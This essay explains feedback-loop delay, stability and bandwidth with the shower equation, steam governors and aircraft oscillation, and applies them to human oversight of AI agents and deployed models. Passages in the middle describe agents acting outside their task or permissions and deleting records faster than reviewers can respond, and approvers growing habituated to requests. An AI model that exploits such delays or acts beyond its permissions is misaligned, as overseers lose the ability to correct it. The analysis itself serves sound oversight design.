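# Loop delay and bandwidth: when a controlled system acts faster than the people correcting it

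## Feedback loops, delay and speed: the terms needed

A feedback loop keeps a system near a desired state by measuring how far the system has strayed from it and acting to reduce the difference. Cruise control uses one to keep a car's speed steady on a hill, and the body uses one to regulate blood sugar. Every loop takes time to act, and this delay limits its bandwidth, the fastest variation it can still reduce. People who oversee AI systems also form a feedback loop. They review what a system has done and step in if something is wrong, but the system may keep working faster than they can read.

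A shower is the usual everyday example. In *The shower equation* (2021), the mathematician Chris Budd describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. Nothing changes at first because the hot water is still travelling through the pipes, so the bather turns the tap further. The water then arrives far too hot. The bather turns it down, and a little later it is too cold again. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalls a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap.

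The plumbing is the controlled system, which control engineers call the plant. The bather is the corrector. In other systems, the corrector could be a thermostat or a government agency. The deviation is the difference between the temperature the bather feels and the one they want. The gain, k, is how strongly the corrector acts per unit of deviation, which here means how far the bather turns the tap for each degree of deviation. The loop delay, τ, is the time from the start of a deviation to the first effect of the resulting correction.

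Budd's model puts these terms into one equation, in which the deviation x changes at a rate that depends on what the deviation was one delay earlier:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

With a gain k of 0.05 per second and a delay τ of 20 seconds, a bather who feels water 10 degrees too cold sets it warming at half a degree per second, but this warming arrives 20 seconds later, whatever the temperature is by then. If there were no delay, the deviation would shrink smoothly towards zero, as e^(−kt), for any positive gain. The delay means that a bather who reacts too strongly overshoots the right temperature and can make the water swing between too hot and too cold.

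### The parts of loop delay

Nearly all of the delay in the shower is the time the water takes to travel through the pipe. A teaching laboratory at the University of Cambridge reproduces this delay with a shower heater and a temperature sensor 2.5 metres downstream, where the shower head would be. The travel time is the volume of the tubing divided by the flow rate. If the tubing were one centimetre in internal diameter, it would hold about 196 cubic centimetres, and at the laboratory's flow rate of 1,500 cubic centimetres per minute the water would take about eight seconds to pass through.

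The pipe is only the last of five parts of the delay. The corrector has to notice the deviation, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and then the action has to take effect. In many loops the earlier parts take as long as the last. *System Dynamics*, by the newsletter writer simularch, describes a car dealer who keeps a stock of cars and sees demand rise. She averages recent sales before she accepts that demand has changed, so her estimate is five days behind. She then spreads the change in her orders over three days, and the cars take another five days to arrive.

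The dealer could remove most of the first five days of delay by reacting to a single day's sales, but those are mostly noise. Any corrector with imperfect measurements faces this trade-off. The process-control consultant Greg McMillan, in *How to Improve Automation by Understanding Self Regulating Process Dynamics*, notes that noise lengthens the delay in automatic loops too, because the controller cannot detect a change until it rises above the noise. Engineers often quote only the dead time, which Control Guru measures from the controller's output signal to the first response of the measured variable. This excludes everything that happens before the controller acts, which may be a small part of the delay when the corrector is a machine but can be most of it when the corrector is a committee.

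The other parts never begin unless someone notices the deviation. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the one condition that no oversight can do without. In the terms used here, a deviation that nobody notices has an infinite loop delay, however quickly people would have corrected it.

### Delay and lag

*Lesson 7* (2006), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on process control, uses a pipe and a tank to distinguish "delay" from "lag", which everyday speech treats as the same thing. The pipe has a pure delay, since dye added at one end doesn't appear at the other until it has travelled the whole length, and then all of it appears. The well-stirred tank has a lag. When dye is added to the water flowing in, the outflow starts to change colour at once and approaches its final colour gradually.

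The time constant, written T here, measures how slow a lag is. According to instrumentation.co.za, a simple lag completes 63.2% of its response to a sudden change in the input in one time constant, whatever the size of the change. It completes about 95% in three time constants.

A lag is easier for the corrector to handle than a pure delay, because a bather whose water begins to warm immediately has some evidence that the tap works. In the car dealer's loop, her averaging and gradual ordering are lags and the delivery time is a pure delay, so their 13-day total is only a rough measure of how late she is.

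Many small lags in a row act almost like a pure delay. The MIT notes show this by splitting one tank into a series of smaller ones with the same total volume. With a single tank, the outflow has made 39% of its change after half a time constant. With twelve small tanks in a row, it has made only about 2% by then, and most of the change happens quickly around the full time constant. The same can happen in an organisation. If a warning passes through twelve people in turn, and each takes a modest and variable time over it, an outside observer may see nothing for weeks and then a sudden decision.

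### Three kinds of controlled system

Engineers also classify controlled systems by how they behave without correction. In the standard test McMillan describes, an engineer switches the automatic controller to manual, makes one step change in its output and observes the response. A self-regulating process settles at a new level. An integrating process keeps moving at a steady rate. A runaway process speeds up until it triggers a safety device. After a single brief disturbance, the resulting deviation behaves as follows in each kind of process.

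| Kind | What the uncorrected deviation does | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulating | Dies away | dx/dt = −x/T | A room that cools back to its usual temperature after someone opens an oven |
| Integrating | Stays | dx/dt = 0 | The level in a tank whose inflow and outflow do not depend on the level |
| Runaway | Grows | dx/dt = p·x | A chemical reactor that heats itself |

In the tank example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lesson 5* (2006), a pump removes water at a fixed rate, so adding an extra bucket leaves the level one bucket too high until somebody acts. GlobalSpec's *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* uses the reactor as its example of a runaway process. Heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat, so the temperature climbs until it reaches a "possibly disastrous" physical limit.

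The time constant T measures how fast a deviation dies away, and is the time it takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size. A growing deviation has a growth rate p instead, though its doubling time, 0.693 divided by p, is usually easier to picture. A deviation with a growth rate of 0.1 per hour doubles about every seven hours.

The effect of a late correction depends on what deviations do when left alone. If they die away, a late corrector may find nothing left to correct and do harm by acting anyway. If they persist without growing, they can still be corrected later, and the harm depends on how long people can live with them. If they grow, every hour of delay increases the correction needed, and beyond a certain delay no corrector can contain them.

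These categories depend partly on how long one watches. McMillan points out that a large, well-mixed vessel is self-regulating in principle, but its temperature seems to ramp over four dead times, the period that matters for control. If such a vessel had a time constant of ten hours and a dead time of one minute, a deviation would shrink by less than 1% in those four minutes. Similarly, a deviation that doubles every year looks constant over a day.

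### Why the ratio matters and the seconds do not

Whether a delay is long or short depends on how quickly the deviation changes and how strongly it is corrected. Measuring time in units of the loop delay, so that s = t/τ, makes this explicit. The equation for a deviation that dies away becomes dx/ds = −(τ/T)·x, the equation for one that grows becomes dx/ds = pτ·x, and Budd's shower equation becomes dx/ds = −kτ·x(s − 1). The coefficients τ/T, pτ and kτ are pure numbers. In the shower above, kτ is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A monthly budget review with a gain of 1 per month and a delay of one month has the same value, so its errors would follow the same curve as the shower's, stretched over months.

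How much delay a corrector can tolerate depends on how fast the error grows. When someone balances a rod upright on their hand, in the simplest model the lean grows exponentially at a rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ the length of the rod. For a rod of half a metre this gives 4.4 per second, so a small lean doubles about every 0.16 seconds. A correction made one second late would come after more than six doublings, when the rod would already have fallen. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström calculates in *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) that a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds can robustly balance only rods longer than about half a metre. A camera-based system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can manage one of 4 centimetres. By contrast, a deviation that doubles every five years grows by only about 1.2% in a month, so a month's delay in correcting it makes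 little difference.

Åström classifies self-regulating processes by the same comparison. He takes three processes with a delay of 1 and time constants of 10, 1 and 0.1, and calls them lag dominated, balanced and delay dominated, respectively. The blending tank in the MIT notes has a delay of 60 seconds and a time constant of 300 seconds, a ratio of 0.2, so it is relatively easy to control. An example process from MathWorks has a delay of 93.9 seconds and a time constant of 40.2 seconds, a ratio of 2.3, and is much harder to control, although its delay is only about 34 seconds longer. According to McMillan, the smallest peak error a controller can achieve is proportional to the dead time and inversely proportional to the main time constant of the process.

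One can therefore improve a loop by shortening its delay or by slowing the system. Meadows lists "the lengths of delays, relative to the rate of system change" among the places to intervene in a system. An earlier version of her essay, which the AYE Conference reproduces, specifies the rates as those of growth, fluctuation and decay.

### Correction afterwards and approval in advance

The bather, the car dealer and the person balancing a rod all respond to something that has already happened. A system can instead propose an action and wait until someone approves it. While the system waits, that action can do no harm, so a slow approver delays the system without making it less safe.

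Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that their outputs change files, accounts or machines. They grade an agent's authority from recommending, through reversible action under approval, to acting directly. Waiting for approval slows an agent down. Suppose an agent takes an action every 5 seconds, and a person needs 60 seconds to approve one. If every action needs approval, the agent completes about 55 actions an hour instead of 720. If only one in fifty needs approval, it completes about 580, but any mistakes in the other 49 have to be corrected afterwards. Zhu and Cai accept that confirming every action can defeat the purpose of delegating.

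Approval can fail too. Zhu and Cai note that requests may come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and that people get used to clicking yes. An approver may also be unable to foresee what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood give the example of changes to complex software, whose effects even its developers often do not understand. If someone approves such a change and a fault shows up a week later, the approval has not shortened the loop delay for that fault.

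Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation, "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact, and "supervision" for both. Most policy writing calls all of it human oversight. They also describe a "speed mismatch", in which harm happens faster than people can understand and react. Fuel injection in a car engine is far too quick for a person to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand. Bank fraud is often quick too, but correcting it afterwards works tolerably well because a bank that catches it in time can reverse the payment.

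### The terms applied to AI oversight

Oversight of AI means different things at different levels. Someone supervising a single agent's run may need to act within minutes, while a regulator is concerned with how a whole industry develops its models.

| Term | One agent's run | A deployed model | The development of new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The agent with its tools, permissions and surroundings | The model across all its users | The laboratories' research and training |
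| Corrector | The user or operator | The developer's staff and the firms that deploy the model | Company boards, regulators, legislatures |
| Deviation | Actions outside the task or the permissions | A harmful behaviour that recurs across users | Dangerous abilities that outpace the safeguards |
| Correction | Interrupt, cancel, undo | Filter, retrain or withdraw the model | A new rule, a pause, a condition on release |
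| Loop delay ends when | The agent stops or changes course | The change reaches users | The laboratories change what they do |
| Approval in advance | Confirming an action before the agent takes it | Tests before release | A risk assessment before a training run |

For a single run, the controlled system includes the model, the surrounding software and the environment. Zhu and Cai count all three as parts of the acting system, since the same model with wider permissions can do much more damage before anyone stops it. All three kinds of deviation can occur within one run. An agent may misread a file and correct the mistake when a test fails. It may delete a record, which stays deleted. Or it may build each new step on an early error, so that every step adds more to undo.

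Deviation carries over from engineering least easily of all the terms in the table. A thermometer can measure the bather's deviation in degrees, but there is no agreed unit for how far an agent has strayed from what its user wanted, so the gain has no exact value either. Manheim and Homewood note that control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback, and general-purpose AI often provides neither. Times are easier to measure. One can record when an agent began to go wrong, when somebody noticed and when it stopped, and compare the intervals between these events with the time the damage took to spread.

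## Why late corrections make a loop oscillate

A late correction can turn a single deviation into an endless oscillation, even if the system would have stayed still if left alone. The simplest case is an integrating process, where a deviation stays the same size until someone acts on it.

### A sequence to work out by hand

Suppose a team adjusts a deployed chatbot once a month because it refuses too many harmless requests. The team's figures are always a month old, so each adjustment is proportional to last month's deviation rather than this month's:

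next value = present value − k × previous value

The gain k is the fraction of the old deviation that each adjustment removes. Suppose the deviation, measured in excess refusals per hundred requests, has been 1 for two months. A negative deviation means the chatbot refuses too little.

With k = 1, the first adjustment subtracts 1 and brings the deviation to 0, where it ought to stay. But the team's newest figures still show a deviation of 1, so it subtracts 1 again and the deviation becomes −1. A month later the figures show 0 and the team changes nothing. Then they show −1 for two months running, and the team adds 1 each time, which takes the deviation back through 0 to 1. The cycle lasts six months and repeats for ever. Other gains give different results:

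| Gain k | Deviation, month by month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 | Settles without overshooting |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13, 0, 0.06 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Repeats for ever |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17 | Swings wider and wider |

If the figures were up to date, a gain of 1 would remove the deviation in one month, and any gain between 0 and 2 would eventually shrink it toward zero. With figures one month old, only gains between 0 and 1 do so.

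To find the limits exactly, assume that each value is λ times the one before. The rule then becomes λ² − λ + k = 0, with the solutions λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. For k up to 1/4, both solutions are real and between 0 and 1, so the deviation shrinks without oscillating. For larger k they are complex, so the deviation oscillates, and the size of the oscillation is multiplied by √k at each step. It therefore shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Lawson and Braverman (2022), in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, quote a general test for equations of this form, which also shows that the deviation dies out for k between 0 and 1.

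The older the figures, the smaller the adjustments must be. The highest stable gain falls from 1 to about 0.62 when the figures are two months old and about 0.45 when they are three. Preventing swings altogether requires an even lower gain. According to *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009), a gain of at most m^m/(m+1)^(m+1) is low enough when the delay is m steps. That limit is 1/4 for one step, about 0.15 for two and about 0.11 for three.

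Lawson and Braverman apply this kind of mathematics to hunting and fishing quotas. In their model, a population grows towards a ceiling between harvests, and each harvest removes a fixed fraction of the number counted at an earlier harvest. Their formulas imply that when managers choose the fraction that gives the largest long-run catch, small deviations of the population follow exactly the rule above, with the harvested fraction as k. If the count is one harvest old, small deviations die out, because the fraction is always below 1. If the count is two harvests old, the population becomes unstable when the fraction exceeds 0.62, but a fraction of 0.62 gives the largest catch only for a population that could grow nearly sevenfold between harvests.

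Large deviations are more dangerous. If managers counted 1,000 fish two harvests ago and only 350 remain, a quota of 40% of the old count allows a catch of 400, more than the whole stock. Lawson and Braverman point out that harvesting models without a delay show only a gradual decline to extinction and mostly fail to explain sudden collapses.

### The continuous version

Budd's shower equation, dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ), is the same rule with continuous correction instead of monthly steps. What happens depends only on the product kτ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, lists the cases:

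- If kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the deviation falls smoothly to zero.
- If kτ is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the deviation overshoots again and again, but the swings die away.
- If kτ is exactly π/2, the deviation can swing for ever at the same size.
- If kτ is above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

The monthly rule approaches these limits as its steps become shorter relative to the delay. Its highest stable gain times the number of steps in the delay is 1 for one step, 1.24 for two and 1.34 for three, and this product tends to π/2 as the number of steps grows.

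The shower in the previous section has a gain of 0.05 per second and a delay of 20 seconds, so kτ is 1 and its swings die away. If the water suddenly turns 10 degrees too cold, it starts to warm after 20 seconds and reaches the right temperature after 40. But the bather felt cold water and kept turning up the heat until that moment, so the last 20 seconds of adjustments are still on their way through the pipe. The water keeps warming until it is 5 degrees too hot, at 60 seconds, then swings back to about 2.4 degrees too cold, at about 107 seconds.

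With a gain of about 0.079 per second, kτ would be π/2 and the water could swing forever with a period of 80 seconds, four times the delay. Substituting x = cos(ωt) into the equation, where ω is the angular frequency in radians per second, shows where this period comes from. The left side becomes −ω sin(ωt). If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2, the delayed cosine is a sine and the right side is −k sin(ωt). The two sides agree when ω = k, which makes kτ equal to π/2 and the period 2π/ω equal to 4τ. The University of Arizona's *Hopf bifurcations and delay differential equations* derives the same boundary in a few lines.

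In such a swing, the correction for the largest deviation arrives just as the deviation passes through zero, and pushes it out on the other side. The correction pushes the deviation towards zero for half of each cycle and away for the other half, so the swing neither shrinks nor grows. The correction would spend more time reducing the deviation than increasing it if the delay were shorter than a quarter of the cycle, and more time increasing it if the delay were longer.

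The chatbot's cycle lasted six months rather than four because the cycle is four times the effective delay, which was a month and a half instead of a month. Each adjustment takes the deviation from one monthly value to the next, so its midpoint comes half a month after the present value and a month and a half after the value the team used.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Delay equations in biology* checks the theory against a simulation of a population in which crowding slows growth only after a delay. With a growth rate of 2, the theory puts the stability limit at a delay of π/4, about 0.785, and predicts swings with a period of about 3.14. A simulation with a delay of 0.8, just past the limit, produced a steady cycle with a period of 3.31. In the simple equation such swings would grow forever, but real systems usually contain something that stops them growing, just as a shower tap can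 only turn so far. A loop past its limit may therefore settle into a large, regular cycle.

### Phase margin and delay margin

Engineers usually describe this failure in terms of frequency, which lets them analyse loops too complicated to solve by hand. Any varying signal is a sum of sine waves. A delay of τ seconds doesn't change a wave's strength, but it makes a wave of angular frequency ω arrive late by ωτ radians, which is its phase lag. *Recitation 11* (Frazzoli, 2010) gives the example of a wave with a period of 10 seconds. A delay of 2.5 seconds makes it a quarter of a cycle late, or 90 degrees. The same delay would make a wave with a period of 5 seconds half a cycle late, so its peaks would arrive where its troughs should be.

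A correction should oppose the deviation, but if the loop delays it by half a cycle (180 degrees), it reinforces the deviation. Whether the swing then grows depends on its strength after one trip round the loop. In the shower, a swing of angular frequency ω returns with k/ω times its original strength, so slow swings come back stronger and fast ones weaker. At the crossover frequency, which here equals k, a swing comes back at the same strength.

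The phase margin is the further lag that the loop could take at the crossover frequency before the total reached 180 degrees. The delay margin converts this angle into time:

delay margin = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency

Even without a pipe, the shower loop has a lag of 90 degrees at every frequency, because the bather's correction sets how fast the temperature changes, and the temperature peaks a quarter of a cycle after its rate of change does. The phase margin without the pipe is therefore 180 − 90 = 90 degrees, or 1.571 radians. With a crossover frequency of 0.05 radians per second, the loop stays stable with a total delay of up to 1.571/0.05, or 31.4 seconds. The pipe accounts for 20 seconds, so the delay margin is 11.4 seconds. If the bather also took 12 seconds to notice each change in temperature, the swings would grow.

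In Frazzoli's notes, a delay reduces the phase margin by the crossover frequency times the delay. In the shower example, the pipe's delay reduces the margin by 0.05 × 20 = 1 radian, which leaves 0.571 radians, or about 33 degrees.

A higher gain makes the loop more sensitive to delay because it moves the crossover to a higher frequency, where each second of delay produces more lag. A worked exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, an online chapter on control, begins with a phase margin of about 100 degrees and a crossover at 0.5 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of 3.49 seconds. Multiplying the gain by ten moves the crossover to about 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin to about 85 degrees, which cuts the delay margin to 0.296 seconds.

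Frazzoli suggests two remedies for a loop whose phase margin is too small. The engineer can reduce the gain or add "phase lead", which means acting on how fast the deviation is changing as well as on its size. For example, a bather who feels the water warming quickly could stop turning the tap before the water reaches the right temperature. Noisy measurements make this harder because they obscure the trend.

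### Correcting more gently

If a deviation doesn't change on its own, a corrector can always satisfy kτ < π/2, however long the delay, by choosing a small enough k, but recovery is then slower. At kτ = 1/e, the highest value that avoids overshooting, about 16% of the deviation remains four delays after the disturbance and about 7% remains after five. In the shower, water that starts 10 degrees too cold is still 0.7 degrees too cold after 100 seconds. The same recovery would take five months with a one-month delay, and ten years for a legislature that took two years to respond.

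Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove a much more general version of this result. Their proof uses the poles of the controlled system, numbers that describe how its deviations behave without correction. A pole at p contributes a term that changes as e^(pt). A self-regulating process has a negative pole, an integrating process a pole at zero, and a runaway process a positive pole. They show that if the only unstable poles are at zero, an engineer can design a controller with a delay margin as large as desired. To do this, they construct a family of controllers that respond only to slower and slower variations, because even a long delay is a small fraction of a cycle when the variations are slow enough.

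The theorem also covers a system with several poles at zero, such as a drifting object that keeps moving at a constant speed until someone pushes back. It does not cover a system that keeps swinging by itself without the swings growing, such as a frictionless pendulum, because its unstable poles are not at zero. The largest achievable delay margin for such a system is one period of the swing. When deviations grow, the delay margin also has a finite limit, which depends on how fast they grow.

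For self-regulating processes, a low gain can keep the loop stable however long the delay. *Delay and delay margin* explains that if a loop is too weak to return a swing of any frequency at full strength, it has no crossover frequency, and no delay can make it unstable. With a stronger corrector, the maximum stable gain depends on the delay. Without delay, a process with a time constant of one second, such as a small tank that mixes quickly, would be stable at any positive gain. *Delay and delay margin* finds that a delay of 0.2 seconds limits the gain to about 8.4, and Frazzoli finds that a delay of one second limits it to 2.26.

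These results matter for human oversight because they show that slow correction can work, though people often treat it as bound to fail. If a deployed model has a fault that stays the same size, developers who respond months later can still remove it without causing swings, as long as they make moderate changes and wait to see the results. They are more likely to cause swings if they respond to an alarming report with a drastic change, then respond to complaints about that change with another. The fault continues to do harm until they remove it, and whether this is acceptable depends on the tolerance M, the largest deviation that does no unacceptable harm.

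A large delay margin also does not prove that a loop does anything useful. Middleton and Miller remark that a controller that never acts has an infinite delay margin with any stable system. Similarly, an oversight board that never intervened would be stable in this sense but would correct nothing.

### Hunting in governors

Engineers met this problem in steam engines long before anyone had a theory of it. A governor keeps an engine at a steady speed. In James Watt's version, two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. Some governors made the speed rise and fall continually, a fault known as hunting.

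According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, improvements by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin led his colleague James Clerk Maxwell to model governors mathematically. In *On Governors* (1868), Maxwell reports that as Jenkin's adjustable governor regulated the speed more and more rapidly, it eventually began a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. He observed that inventors naturally concentrate on how a machine is meant to act and tend to overlook such motions.

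He distinguished four ways in which a disturbance can develop. It can grow steadily, shrink steadily, oscillate with growing swings or oscillate with shrinking swings, and a good governor allows only the two that shrink. For Jenkin's governor he derived the condition for stability:

(F/M + Y/B) · Y/B > G/B

M is the inertia of the engine and B that of the governor's moving wheel. F measures how strongly a change in speed drives the wheel, G how strongly the wheel's movement brakes the engine, and Y the friction that resists the wheel. If G is too large compared with Y, the governor oscillates. Maxwell's remedy was to increase Y by attaching a weight to the wheel and hanging it in a thick liquid. The liquid damps the wheel's motion, so the wheel is less likely to overshoot the right position.

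Maxwell's equations of the governor contain inertia and friction but no pure delay. The governor lags because its heavy parts take time to start and stop. Callender, Hartree and Porter studied the effect of a fixed delay in *Time-Lag in a Control System* (1936).

### Pilot-induced oscillation

A person can cause the same kind of oscillation as a governor. Suppose a pilot sees the aircraft's nose too high and pushes the stick forward. The nose responds late, so the pilot pushes further, and then the nose drops too far. The pilot pulls back, again too late, and the aircraft pitches up and down in larger and larger swings. Each correction looks reasonable given what the pilot can see at the time. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation, though the delay may come from the aircraft as much as from the pilot.

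In a well-known example, a prototype of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed on 2 February 1989 while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot escaped with minor injuries. The control engineer Gunter Stein discussed the accident in a lecture later that year, published as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). The Gripen was unstable by design, so a computer had to correct its attitude continually as well as carry out the pilot's commands.

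Stein gave his lecture before the official investigation had finished, and he relied on media reports. These suggested that the control hardware had worked, but that the control laws, the rules by which the computer moved the aircraft's control surfaces, had become unstable when those surfaces reached their maximum speed. His account concerns the control laws rather than the pilot's movements. The pilot's reaction time was only one source of delay in the loop, which also included the computer and the control surfaces.

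The limit on the surfaces' speed delays large corrections more than small ones. Suppose a control surface can turn at most 40 degrees per second. It can follow a command that swings 5 degrees either way once a second, which needs a top speed of about 31 degrees per second. A swing of 10 degrees either way needs about 63, so the surface falls behind the command and adds lag to the loop. If the pilot responds to this lag with larger movements, the surface falls further behind.

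Stein demonstrates the effect with a simulation of the X-29, an American research aircraft about twice as unstable as the Gripen. The simulated aircraft overshot small commands by about 100% but then settled. With larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very slight further increase in command size made the aircraft diverge. Tests with only small commands would not have revealed the divergence.

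Saab's engineers redesigned the Gripen's control laws after the crash, but there was a limit to how gentle they could make the corrections, because the aircraft is unstable and its nose would have drifted before they took effect. Stein explains that designers can reduce the effect of the speed limit by assuming a lower bandwidth, but that control then becomes less precise, especially in an unstable aircraft.

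## Which slow drifts a delayed loop can follow

A stable loop recovers from a single disturbance, but most controlled systems face disturbances that never stop. For example, a deployed chatbot's rate of mistaken refusals keeps drifting as users change their habits and developers release new versions of the software around it. A delayed corrector can follow a slow drift, but a drift that is too fast has often changed direction by the time a correction takes effect, so the correction pushes the wrong way.

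### The sensitivity function

To find out how fast is too fast, engineers take a drift that swings up and down at a single frequency and compare the size of the swing with and without correction. The ratio is the sensitivity, S:

S = deviation with correction ÷ deviation without correction

A sensitivity of 0.1 means the loop removes nine tenths of the deviation. At 1 the loop makes no difference, and at 2 it doubles the deviation. The sensitivity function, S, gives this value for each drift frequency. Åström describes feedback as a filter on the uncorrected deviation that reduces frequencies where S is below 1 and amplifies those where S is above 1. Since any drift is a sum of sine waves, S determines how the loop changes any drift.

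Here, a loop's bandwidth is the frequency at which S first reaches 1. Many textbooks instead define it by how well the loop follows commands. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997), for example, defines it as the frequency at which the output swings only 71% as far as the command. The two definitions can give very different bandwidths for a loop with a delay.

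### The simple loop, cautiously tuned

The shower equation needs one more term to include a drift. If the temperature would change at a rate r(t) without correction, then

dx/dt = r(t) − k · x(t − τ)

For a drift of angular frequency ω, this gives

S = ω / √(ω² + k² − 2kω · sin(ωτ))

For very slow drifts, S, the share of the deviation that remains, is close to ω/k, so halving the frequency ω halves S. The loop reduces the deviation (S is below 1) when 2ω · sin(ωτ) is less than k.

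Suppose the bather wants a phase margin of 60 degrees, a fairly cautious choice. The loop has a margin of 90 degrees without the delay, so the delay may use up 30 degrees. This makes kτ equal to π/6, or about 0.52, which gives a gain of 0.026 per second in a shower with a 20-second delay. S reaches 1 when ωτ is also π/6, which corresponds to a drift with a period of 12τ. The table gives S for other periods, with the equivalent times for three delays.

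| Period of the drift | S | Delay of 1 minute | Delay of 1 day | Delay of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120τ | 0.10 | 2 hours | 4 months | 10 years |
| 24τ | 0.50 | 24 minutes | 24 days | 2 years |
| 12τ | 1.00 | 12 minutes | 12 days | 1 year |
| 6τ | 1.61 | 6 minutes | 6 days | 6 months |
| 4τ | 1.50 | 4 minutes | 4 days | 4 months |
| 2τ | 0.99 | 2 minutes | 2 days | 2 months |

For periods of 12τ or more, S is very nearly 12τ divided by the period. The loop therefore cuts a drift tenfold only if the drift's period is about 120 times the delay. The loop does the most harm at a period of about 5.4τ, where it makes the deviation 63% larger. For periods shorter than about 2τ, S stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so the corrections make little difference.

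If a team's changes to a chatbot take a month to reach users, a problem that comes and goes once a year, such as one tied to the school calendar, will swing just as much as if the team had done nothing. A problem with a six-month cycle will be about 60% worse than if the team had done nothing. With a delay of one day, the same tuning rule would allow a much higher gain, and the team could reduce the yearly swing to about 3% of its uncorrected size.

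A higher gain extends the bandwidth a little but makes the amplification much worse. The shower in the earlier examples, with a kτ of 1, reduces drifts with periods longer than about 8.5τ, or 170 seconds, but roughly triples those with a period of about 90 seconds. Even a loop on the edge of instability reduces only drifts with periods longer than about 6.5τ.

More elaborate controllers face a similar limit. Johansson's control theory lecture *Limitations and Conflicts* gives a rule of thumb that if the loop may at most double a disturbance, its bandwidth can be no more than about 1/τ radians per unit of time, which corresponds to a period of about 6.3τ. Johansson derives the rule by approximating the delay, so the exact number matters less than its dependence on τ. To follow drifts twice as fast, a corrector has to halve its delay.

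If bandwidth is defined by how well a loop follows commands, the cautiously tuned loop's bandwidth extends to a period of about 5.2τ. At that period, the loop follows commands moderately well but amplifies disturbances by more than 60%. Likewise, a company that promptly carries out its board's instructions may still be poor at correcting problems the board hasn't foreseen.

### Bode's integral

The amplification is not just a flaw of the simple loop. In the 1940s, the engineer Hendrik Bode found a relation that limits every design. For a stable loop with a delay, in which deviations do not grow by themselves, it takes the form

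∫ ln S dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the loop reduces deviations and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas cancel. If a loop cuts deviations tenfold over some band of frequencies, it must amplify them tenfold over another band of the same width, or by about 26% over a band ten times as wide. Width is measured in radians per second, so bands of slow drifts are narrow, and reducing those drifts requires little amplification elsewhere. For example, the band between periods of ten years and five years is far narrower than the band between ten days and five days. If deviations grow by themselves, the integral is positive and the loop must amplify more than it reduces.

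Seron and colleagues show that, for the simplest loops, this result requires a delay. Their example is a self-regulating process with a corrector that responds in proportion to the deviation. Without a delay, this loop reduces some frequencies and amplifies none. Their theorem implies that any delay makes the integral zero, so the loop must amplify some frequencies. The amplified drifts may be so fast that they hardly occur in practice if the delay is a millisecond, but a delay of a month puts them among the changes that people notice.

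A loop can still be very useful under this constraint if most disturbances are slow. The designer then reduces the slow drifts and accepts amplification at frequencies where there is little disturbance. If the disturbances speed up while the delay stays the same, a loop that used to help can start to make things worse, even though the corrector is working exactly as before.

### Available bandwidth

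Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. He argues that the designer can't make the dirt unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies, because the loop would have to respond very precisely over a huge range of frequencies, and physical systems do not behave that precisely.

Stein defines the available bandwidth as the range of frequencies over which the loop responds nearly as its designer intended. Above that range, the designer can guarantee only that the response dies away quickly. The equipment sets this limit, so a cleverer control rule cannot raise it. For a person balancing a stick, Stein puts the limit at about 2 cycles per second, because of how fast people can perceive, think and move.

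Almost all of the amplification therefore has to fit inside the available bandwidth. Suppose S must be at most α at every frequency up to ω₁, and the available bandwidth is Ω. If the small remainder beyond Ω is ignored, then somewhere between ω₁ and Ω the sensitivity must be at least

(1/α)^(ω₁/(Ω − ω₁))

For a tenfold reduction, α is 0.1. A loop that achieves this over the lowest tenth of the available bandwidth must amplify some drift by a factor of at least 1.29. This minimum rises to 2.15 for the lowest quarter and 10 for the lowest half. Seron and colleagues prove a more careful version that allows for the remainder, and find that a wider bandwidth eases the trade-off.

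The same idea applies loosely to an institution. A committee whose meetings often slip by two or three weeks can plan around changes that last a few years, but nobody can predict how it will respond to changes that last a few weeks. Requiring it to control the changes in between much better, with the same staff and procedures, is likely to make it overreact to the fastest changes it can respond to.

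### Predicting the present

A corrector can try to compensate for the delay by calculating the system's current state. If a bather knows that water takes 20 seconds to travel through the pipe and remembers every turn of the tap, they can work out what water is already on its way and stop turning the tap before the warm water arrives.

Davison and Tonita (2005), in *Performance Limitations in Control Systems with Sensor Time Delays*, study this method for systems whose deviations do not grow. Their work began with radiotherapy, where a computer needs time to locate a tumour in an image before the machine can adjust its beam. They prove that a model of the system can make the loop follow commands as well as it would with up-to-date measurements, but that the loop remains more sensitive to errors in the model than it would be without the delay. If the system changes in a way the model doesn't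 include, the corrector cannot respond until the change appears in the delayed measurements.

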